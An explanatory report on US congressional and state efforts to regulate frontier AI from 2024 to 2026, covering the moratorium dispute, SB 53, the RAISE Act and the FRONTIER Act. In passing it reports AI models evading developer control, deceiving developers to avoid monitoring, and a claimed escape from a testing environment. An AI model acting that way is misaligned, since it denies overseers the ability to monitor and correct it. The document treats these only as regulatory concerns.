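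Two of the members, Lieu and Bill Foster, later took part in a meeting of policymakers and security experts, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk*. The participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous AI could pose serious risks to the economy, national security and global stability, though timelines were uncertain and the concept of AGI was contested. They thought the danger would grow as AI systems gained particular abilities, such as stronger reasoning, and did not depend on a single AGI threshold. This view was compatible with the task force members' failure to agree on a definition or a date in 2024.

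## Reactions to the report and the 2025 dispute over state AI laws

Few people complained in December 2024 that the report left out AGI and loss of control. Most of those who commented publicly judged the report by how it treated their own subject, such as privacy, discrimination or the cost of regulation. Five months later, House Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and members who had signed the report took opposite sides.

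### What the commentators wanted

Business groups were pleased with the report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that the findings "closely align" with its own call for sector-by-sector regulation, and hoped the next Congress would pass a national privacy law that overrode state ones. The Chamber did not mention catastrophic risk. Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* quotes JD Harriman, a lawyer who has worked on patents for Apple and Pixar. He welcomed the incremental approach, saying that over-regulation had stifled many technologies before anyone fully understood them.

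Policy researchers disagreed about whether the report was specific. Among the fifteen reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation praised it for setting out precisely what to regulate, who should do it and how. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which wants stricter control of the industry, said it had "few meaningful policy recommendations" and leaned heavily towards adopting AI. Brennan was more accurate about the level of detail, since the report proposes few actual rules. But Castro wanted existing agencies to do most of the regulating, and the report was specific enough for that.

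Civil rights groups welcomed the members' acknowledgement that AI can discriminate, and asked for laws to follow. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who had spoken to the Task Force, wanted regular testing and a ban on biased AI. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also approved of addressing "real – not speculative – harms", in a passage about deepfakes, digital identity and open-source AI. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who wanted quite different laws from the ACLU, had praised the same contrast between real and speculative harms. He wanted to restrain regulation in general, while the ACLU was worried about free speech and privacy.

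Two of the fifteen came close to discussing catastrophe. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, wrote that weak data privacy was the real "x-risk" (existential risk). Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that the report relied on dealing with harm after it had happened. She wanted safety requirements early in development and cited social media as an example of the harm caused by waiting. Her argument is stronger for a dangerous open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once it is released, than for most of the products she had in mind.

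Only Chilson addressed catastrophe directly. He congratulated the members on "rejecting alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios", but the report omits such scenarios rather than arguing against them.

The collection also quotes Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, but only his praise for a "landmark report". The center's full statement also expressed "serious reservations" about the report's neglect of catastrophic risk. The center found the word "catastrophic" once in the report's 273 pages, in a footnote. It complained that the members assumed AI could never coach terrorists in building CBRN weapons, and that they did not discuss AI agents escaping human control. Green-Lowe made the case again in The Hill in January, according to Center for AI Policy's *Hill Op-Ed* (2025).

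The complaint about loss of control was correct, but the one about CBRN weapons was partly unfair, because the members had asked Congress to evaluate the threat. Counting uses of the word "catastrophic" is a cruder test, because the members discussed weapons and cyberattacks without calling them that.

The center wanted a new federal regulator, a Frontier AI Administration, and complained that the members gave too little detail about how or when new rules would come. In February 2025, Kudrin and colleagues, one of whom worked for Google, thought it was unclear whether the report would influence Congress, because the new administration preferred light regulation. They did not raise catastrophic risk either.

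### The chapter on federal preemption

Several of the fifteen commentators were already arguing about state AI laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought the report's failure to deal with them could make its other recommendations irrelevant. Venzke wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, while Castro thought the report had highlighted the benefits of a single national framework.

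*Federal preemption* is the overriding of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can choose how much room to leave the states. The chapter on preemption (pages 23 to 30) describes several ways to do this. Applied to a frontier model, three of them would work like this:

- **Floor:** Congress requires developers to test for help with biological weapons, and New York may require more.
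- **Ceiling:** Congress requires the same test, and no state may require more.
- **Temporary ban:** states may not regulate the model for a set period, whether or not Congress has written any rules of its own.

The members found preemption complex, with benefits and drawbacks. A single rule is easier for a small company to follow than fifty, but states can experiment and adapt their laws to local needs. The chapter recommended only that Congress commission a study of the federal and state rules that already apply to AI in each sector.

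The proposal was modest, but the study would have been useful for frontier models. It would have shown that after President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, no federal rule required developers to report the results of their safety tests. A ban on state rules would therefore have removed them without a federal replacement.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, without waiting for a study, House Republicans on the Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to the budget bill that contained much of President Trump's domestic programme. The moratorium would stop states and cities from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. It covered existing laws as well as new ones.

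Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the committee's chairman, said the moratorium language came from Obernolte and members of the Task Force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). He cannot have meant the Task Force as a whole, which had not recommended a moratorium. An amendment to remove the moratorium failed by 24 votes to 29. The committee then approved its part of the bill by 30 to 24 along party lines, according to LAist's *Californians would lose AI protections under bill advancing in Congress*. Of the six former Task Force members on the committee, Republicans Obernolte, Neal Dunn, Kat Cammack and Laurel Lee voted in favor, and Democrats Yvette Clarke and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez voted against.

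On 22 May the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* describes the late changes, including an exemption for state laws with criminal penalties. The vote is poor evidence of what the House thought about AI, because the bill was mostly about taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known it contained the moratorium.

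Obernolte argued mainly that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. He said a patchwork of state laws would hurt small companies most and was "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI". Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, counted more than 900 state AI bills in the first three months of 2025, against 743 in all of 2024. But states passed only a little over 130 AI laws in 2024, about one for every six bills Thierer counted that year. Congress considered more than 220 AI bills in 2024 and passed four.

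Obernolte had another reason for acting early. He thought state legislators felt "a creative ownership" over their own privacy laws and had helped to block a national one. He expected the same to happen with AI if every state wrote its own law.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad but replied that a moratorium would give Congress less reason to act. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, made a similar point in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025), the record of a hearing on 4 June. He wanted one national standard and would accept a pause until the end of that Congress, about a year and a half away, but he called a ten-year pause a ban. Both sides had some evidence. State laws do create interests that resist replacing them, and Congress had been slow to act even on deepfake pornography, where almost everyone agreed.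 A short pause with a fixed end would have answered both concerns better than a ten-year one.

Nanette Barragán, another California Democrat, told the same hearing that states needed the power to enforce rules on AI in emergency communications. She and Peters had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, California's frontier AI bill, the year before, but opposing that bill was compatible with defending states' right to pass others. The day after the hearing, California House Democrats (2025) sent the Senate a letter expressing "strong objections" to the moratorium.

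State legislators also objected, and more than 250 of them, from all 50 states, signed a letter to Congress, according to *Congress faces opposition from US state lawmakers to moratorium on AI laws* (Whitford, 2025). Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican, called the moratorium "just too big of a hammer to wield" when Congress was not offering its own solution.

Senate rules largely confine this kind of budget bill to spending and revenue. Senators therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, according to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to preserve her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, on a shorter, weaker version, but soon withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove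 the provision, and Trump signed the bill without it three days later.

The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost, and he still wanted to limit state AI laws.

### How former members used the report

Both sides of the dispute cited the Task Force. Ocasio-Cortez told the committee in May that its members had worked on thoughtful proposals but Congress had passed none of them, which she blamed on lobbying by technology companies. She thought a moratorium would ensure further inaction. According to MeriTalk's *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill*, Clarke said Congress should not block the states until it had passed more of its own privacy and AI laws.

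Obernolte appealed to the members' unity more than to their recommendations. In remarks published in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America's AI Opportunity*, he recalled 24 members from both parties coming together and said it "really hurts my heart" to see the moratorium treated as partisan. At a conference on 3 June, he again presented the report as a to-do list for Congress but did not mention the moratorium. Rich McCormick, another Republican who had served on the task force, also supported the moratorium.

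Thierer cited the report in April when he asked the committee for a moratorium. He quoted its aim of keeping the United States the "undisputed leader" in AI, and said that uncoordinated state laws would undermine that aim. He represented the aim fairly, but the report did not recommend a moratorium. The subcommittee that met on 4 June put the preemption chapter in its hearing record, among statements for and against the moratorium. Both sides could cite the chapter, because it lists a temporary ban as an option but the members recommended only a study.

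In February 2026 Obernolte called the moratorium "a messaging amendment" and said he had been "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). Politicians have an obvious reason to describe a defeat this way, and at the June hearing he had defended the moratorium's place in the budget bill in detail. He said then that the government was about to spend $500 million on AI and should not have to navigate 50 sets of state rules. But he had also said in May 2025 that "no one wants this to be 10 years", so his later account was not entirely new.

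By 2026 Obernolte wanted federal rules and preemption in the same law, which was close to what Lieu had asked for two months earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (Saxena, 2025) reports that Lieu did not oppose preemption but wanted a reasonable federal standard first. Lieu said state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing". The two former task force leaders still had to agree on what the standard would contain and how long preemption should last, which the 2026 proposal set at three years.

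### The executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. They considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly supported the idea, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. That attempt also failed, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead.

The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and took steps to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It also called for federal legislation. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* criticised the administration for targeting state laws well before it had a durable federal framework to replace them.

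In *REP LIEU Statement on Trump’s Executive Order Restricting State Regulation of AI*, Lieu (2025) argued that the order was unconstitutional because a president cannot create law or preempt state authority alone. He was right that the order could not repeal a state law. But a president can direct the Justice Department to sue, and a state that needs broadband money may comply before a judge rules.

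Obernolte praised the order, particularly for naming subjects that states should regulate, including child safety, data centres and state governments' own purchases of AI. Catastrophic risk was not on the list, although the order left room to add other topics. A month later Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, used the report to support the administration. He said its findings and recommendations were "well aligned" with the president's AI strategy (Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing*). That was true of the report's support for research and American leadership, but not of its preemption chapter, which called for a study before Congress chose an approach.

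### The first state laws on catastrophic risk

While Congress argued, two states passed the first American statutes that put binding duties on frontier developers specifically to reduce catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, along with a report for each new frontier model. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

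New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's executive order, with agreed changes that brought it close to California's law. Large developers must publish and follow safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

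California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control. The Center for AI Policy had looked for this last danger in the House report and not found it.

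Neither law requires a licence or sets a minimum level of safety for models. They mostly require companies to disclose their plans and report what goes wrong, so a company with weak safeguards can comply if it describes them honestly and follows its own plan. But the reports give officials evidence they would otherwise lack, and advocates of waiting had said they wanted such evidence.

The House moratorium would have blocked both laws because they regulate AI models specifically. Its exemption for criminal penalties would not have applied, since both laws rely on civil fines. Obernolte had pointed out that states could still apply general laws against fraud and deception, but no general law requires a company to publish a plan for preventing a catastrophe. Thierer had written that "at a minimum" a moratorium should stop states from regulating the underlying power or capabilities of frontier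 models, and gave SB 1047 as his example.

He described the pause as a "learning period" in which experts could find out which problems needed regulation. A pause that also banned disclosure laws would have made that harder. The precedents he cited also suggested that a pause could last a long time. Congress banned certain state taxes on the internet for three years in 1998, and made the ban permanent in 2016. It limited safety regulation of private human spaceflight in 2004, and that limit is due to expire in 2028. A ten-year moratorium enacted in July 2025 would have lasted until 2035, probably past the point when Altman thought superintelligence might arrive.

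Catastrophic risk played little part in the defeat of the moratorium, whose opponents talked mostly about children, deepfakes, discrimination, musicians and states' rights. SB 53 was able to become law partly because senators wanted to protect other state laws.

Obernolte's case for a national rule is nevertheless strong for frontier models. Their developers offer the same model everywhere, and an engineered pathogen would spread across state borders. His concern about start-ups applies much less, because the main duties in SB 53 fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which can afford to file similar reports in two states.

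## How the Task Force's chairman came to sponsor a catastrophic-risk bill

In 2023, Obernolte was telling audiences that films had taught them to fear the wrong thing about AI. The moratorium he defended in 2025 would have removed the states' rules for AI developers without replacing them. In 2026 he tried again with Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had argued against him, and this time the proposal included federal rules. On 23 July he introduced a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an AI model that was about to cause a catastrophe.

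### The draft of June 2026

On 4 June Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, seeking comments before introducing a bill. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana joined them, as did Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Of the six, only Obernolte and Franklin had served on the Task Force. Franklin said the draft "builds on the bipartisan House AI Task Force", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Peters had signed the 2024 letter complaining about "hypothetical existential risks" in California's SB 1047.

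According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have required AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. It would also have protected employees who reported violations, written CAISI into law, and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times what Obernolte and Lieu had proposed for a single year in their 2024 bill.

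The Task Force's report made no forecast about AI itself, a gap that two of the draft's provisions on jobs would have partly filled. The Labor Department would have published employment forecasts two, four and eight years ahead for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, giving a range for each forecast and later checking its accuracy. The National Science Foundation would have held a prize competition every six months for predictions about AI and work, including how well models would score on benchmarks.

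In return, the draft would have overridden for three years state laws that specifically targeted the development of AI models. That idea had already caused Trahan trouble, Roll Call (2026) reported. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but listed opponents in industry, civil society and organised labour. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected it to fail in committee or in the House.

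The sponsors then rewrote the frontier-model section and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The new bill left out the whistleblower protections, the CAISI funding and the forecasts.

### What the bill counts as a catastrophe

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of these things:

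- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Much of this comes from SB 53, a 2025 California law. The two definitions open with almost identical wording, as the statute's text on Counsel Stack shows.

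The definition leaves out risks from information that people can already find in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. But the clause on weapons covers only help that is "not publicly available", and it does not specify that the public source must be something other than a foundation model. A developer could argue that help is publicly available once a Chinese open-weight model offers it.

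The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. That is roughly five times what outsiders estimate GPT-4 used. The official in charge could raise this threshold but not lower it. Raising it would make sense if ordinary models came to need more computing power, but developers are also learning to get the same abilities from less. If someone could train a model as good at hacking as today's best with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the bill would not cover it, however dangerous it was.

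### What developers would have to do

The duties increase with a company's size, which the bill measures over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | The above, plus a public risk framework, a yearly audit, registration and regular reports on internal use |
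| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | The above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

A large developer would start by writing a *frontier AI framework*, its plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. In it, the developer would have to explain which test results would worry it, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The developer would have to publish and follow the framework, and an independent auditor would check its compliance once a year.

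Before or when releasing a new model, the developer would publish a *model card*, a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. The developer could black out trade secrets and security details but would have to give the government the full version.

Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department. Reportable incidents include theft of the weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk. None of these has to cause harm to be reportable, so officials would also hear about near misses. Houchin supported the bill partly because, she said, an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER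 Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill only partly meets her concern, because the reports are confidential and Congress would receive a yearly summary that does not name the companies.

The bill also covers models that a company uses but has not released. A large developer would have to report on the catastrophic risks of its internal use at least every three months, unless it agreed on another schedule with the government. These reports matter for loss of control because companies may use their most capable systems for AI research long before selling them. But a company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would be exempt from these reports, and if it released no models, it would have to report only incidents.

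### How safe is acceptable

For the very large developers, the bill adds *independent verification organisations*, outside assessors that judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. Auditors who check whether the company followed its plan do not assess the plan itself. The verification organisations would have to be licensed by the government and independent of the AI industry, and would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to their recommendations. The bill would fine a developer for failing to respond, but does not clearly fine it for responding that it disagrees.

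The assessors would apply a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the chance of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, the natural reading is that a model passes when

*B* > *p* × *L*, or *p* < *B*/*L*.

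Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. It would meet the bill's standard if the chance of catastrophe were anything below 2 percent, which most people would consider alarmingly high. If the chance were 1.9 percent and a $1 billion safeguard would reduce it to 0.9 percent, the safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $100 billion, a hundred times its cost. The standard would not require it, because the model already passes. A better test would require each further precaution that was worth its cost. The bill's standard also counts all benefits together, even though the developer's shareholders may get much of the gain and strangers may bear most of the harm.

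Still, the standard is a large change for Congress. It requires someone outside the company to consider the likelihood of a disaster that has never happened, which the Task Force had not asked anyone to do.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the assessments might not begin until the second half of 2028. The government would have until the end of June 2027 to write the licensing rules. Once it had licensed the first organisation with room for a client, very large developers would have up to a year to hire an assessor. If no qualified organisation applied for a licence, the assessments would never begin.

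### Emergency orders and fines

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The summary of the June draft does not mention this power. An assessor who found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem, but immediately if there was no time. The order would last up to 45 days, or end sooner if the developer asked for a hearing and got an early decision. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after reviewing the facts again. Except for constitutional claims, courts could review only final orders, so a judge could not quickly release a model while officials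 were still investigating.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. The maximum for most other violations would be $1 million a day. State attorneys general who signed up to receive the reports could also sue over those violations.

These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers have some reason to want this limit. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic withdrew models from all its users rather than risk noncompliance, and concludes that governments and developers face uncertainty without a clear statute. But the clause would also stop a president from using a faster or broader power if the Commerce Department were slow to act.

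An order would work best before a developer published a model's weights. It could forbid the release and would bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer evade it, but it could not retrieve copies that other people had already downloaded.

### CAISI and the states

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the assessors. The Act does not mention CAISI, but the House Science Committee had already approved Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI in June, so the centre could continue its voluntary testing while another office regulated. This might help CAISI, since companies may be more willing to share an unreleased model with an office that cannot fine them. But the Under Secretary would also need CAISI's experts, and the bill provides no budget for hiring others.

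The provisions on state law changed even more between June and July. The draft would have blocked almost any state law aimed at the development of AI models for three years. The bill's ban covers only three subjects (disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports) but has no end date. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still gave the period as three years, which was correct only for the draft.

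The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the bill was aimed at. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because retaliation is not one of the three subjects.

Under the bill, California and New York could no longer tighten their own disclosure rules, but their residents would get some stronger ones. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. The bill's fines also accumulate daily, unlike California's.

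### How the bill compares with the report

| Subject | The Task Force's report (2024) | The FRONTIER Act (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Existing agencies, each in its own field | A new official for frontier developers; existing agencies and states still regulate use | Partly reversed |
| Harms | Demonstrable ones, for synthetic content and open models | Foreseeable ones, including harms nobody has yet suffered | Reversed |
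| Testing | Research and voluntary standards | Compulsory frameworks, audits and incident reports | Reversed |
| Open models | No reason for restrictions at that time | A new risk assessment before the weights are released, and possible emergency orders | Partly reversed |
| Loss of control | Not discussed | A catastrophic risk and a reportable incident | New |
| State law | Study existing rules first | Overrides three kinds of state rule | Study skipped |
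| Innovation | A guiding principle | Main duties start at $1 billion in AI spending | Continued |

The bill departs less from sectoral regulation than it appears to. Obernolte's favourite argument for the sectoral approach, which compared medical devices with video games, was about how people use AI, and the bill leaves the regulation of use to the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies. It regulates development because no agency is responsible for a general-purpose model before anyone has decided what to do with it, a gap the Task Force's report had left open.

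The bill also avoids licensing developers, which Obernolte had opposed since 2023. A large developer would have to register before building or running a frontier model, but this would only involve filing a form and paying a fee, and the government could not refuse the registration. Only the outside assessors would need a licence. The bill's emergency orders, however, would give one official more control over a dangerous model than many licensing schemes would.

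The bill clearly reverses the earlier position on demonstrable harm. A "foreseeable" risk need not have hurt anyone, so a developer could not postpone its framework until somebody had used a model to make a pathogen. The sponsors did not define "foreseeable", so companies will argue over its meaning, as readers could with "demonstrable" in 2024. But they will argue about what a careful developer should have expected, which is a far better question for this kind of danger than whether the disaster has already happened.

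The concerns raised in the report about the rigour of AI testing still apply, and requiring the methods by law cannot make them rigorous. Under the bill, each assessor must propose its own methods, and the government must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete. This could encourage better tests, but it could also lead assessors to report confident conclusions from weak ones.

### Why Obernolte and Trahan acted

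In June, Obernolte spoke of protecting Americans from "emerging risks", the phrase Congress had been using for years. In July he promised to protect them from "catastrophic risk". Both times his reason was that AI was "advancing rapidly", and neither statement mentions a change of mind or an event that caused one. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, his joint article with Trahan, ends by saying that Congress "can't afford to wait", whereas in 2024 he had expected to work on the problem gradually over several years.

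New evidence seems to have mattered more to the other sponsors. Trahan said in June that AI's threats to security, safety and jobs were "here and growing by the day". Houchin cited the escape from the testing environment, and Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire".

The state laws explain Obernolte's timing better. He had wanted a national rule since at least 2025, before any state had a frontier AI law in force. By July 2026 California had one, New York's was due to take effect the following January, and Illinois had a statute or bill. He and Trahan both said developers needed a single standard. Neither said companies had asked them for one, though it would be convenient for a company operating in all 50 states.

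The bill's terms are the best evidence that it was a bargain. Trahan had warned in 2025 that a moratorium would leave Congress with less reason to act. The bill preempts state rules on exactly the subjects where it sets federal ones, and the sponsors' summary describes the preemption in almost those terms. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom had argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise. Obernolte had already failed to override them with Republican votes alone. To win Democratic votes, he had to offer federal rules, and California had written a set that the state's largest AI companies were already following.

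Obernolte probably came to catastrophic risk largely through preemption. He may also have become more worried as the models improved, but his published statements support the first explanation much better.

### Objections and replies

Most early criticism concerned what states would lose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) objected that the June draft would freeze state laws protecting children, workers and consumers. Another critic argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", in a news story that ArcaMax reprinted. The sponsors could partly answer these objections because the draft already exempted laws on how people use AI. But a law about a chatbot's effect on children may also require changes to how the developer trains it.

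The July bill addressed this criticism far better by narrowing the preemption and naming the protection of minors as a matter for the states. Peters said he had supported the first draft so that the sponsors could develop a better bill, and he thanked researchers and civil society groups for their comments. Many state legislators had fought the 2025 moratorium, and the new bill gave state attorneys general the power to sue. Labour groups lost the draft's requirement that employers disclose when AI contributed to mass layoffs, but states could still regulate AI in the workplace.

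Permanent preemption remains the most serious objection from people worried about catastrophe. If the federal rules prove too weak, California could no longer improve its own, and Congress updates its laws slowly. Trahan replied at a Washington event in September that her bill should "just be the start", and Subramanyam called it imperfect but capable of passing. Their case for compromise would be more convincing if the bill still had the draft's three-year limit, which would have forced Congress to return to the subject.

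Opponents of regulation also objected to the bill. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Franklin replied that the bill would affect only a handful of companies and spare start-ups "unnecessary federal red tape". He was right about start-ups, since few spend $1 billion on AI in three years, but some opponents did not want rules for the largest companies either.

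### The bill in December 2026

A commentary in Fortune (2026) warned in August that the argument over preemption could block legislation the country needed. By September the bill had a bigger problem because, just after AI companies issued new warnings about their own models, President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Speaker Mike Johnson, who had created the Task Force with Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, also said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could "self-regulate". Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

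Roll Call found no AI safety bill with enough support to pass. Senators were working on other proposals, including one by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Both leaders of the Task Force were now sponsoring bills that would let the government switch off a frontier model, an idea absent from the report they had signed less than two years earlier.

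The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. No vote on it is known. Saxena reported that even the AI bills that cleared committee that summer were still waiting to reach the House floor in mid-September.

On 16 October Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The FRONTIER Act sets the same thresholds, but Anthropic's draft would require officials to prove the danger in court before blocking a model and would not require outside evaluators to have a licence.

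Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, some safety advocates were "viscerally angry", and Anthropic promised revisions, including to wording on state laws that it admitted was "not precise enough". A milder version of Hashim's complaint could be made about the FRONTIER Act's own clause against other federal restrictions. Even so, by October the critics of Anthropic's draft were using a bill by the Task Force's Republican chairman as an example of stronger regulation.

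The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, pointed out that members of the new Congress want heavier AI regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers a light touch. Londono saw this as an opening for modest rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.
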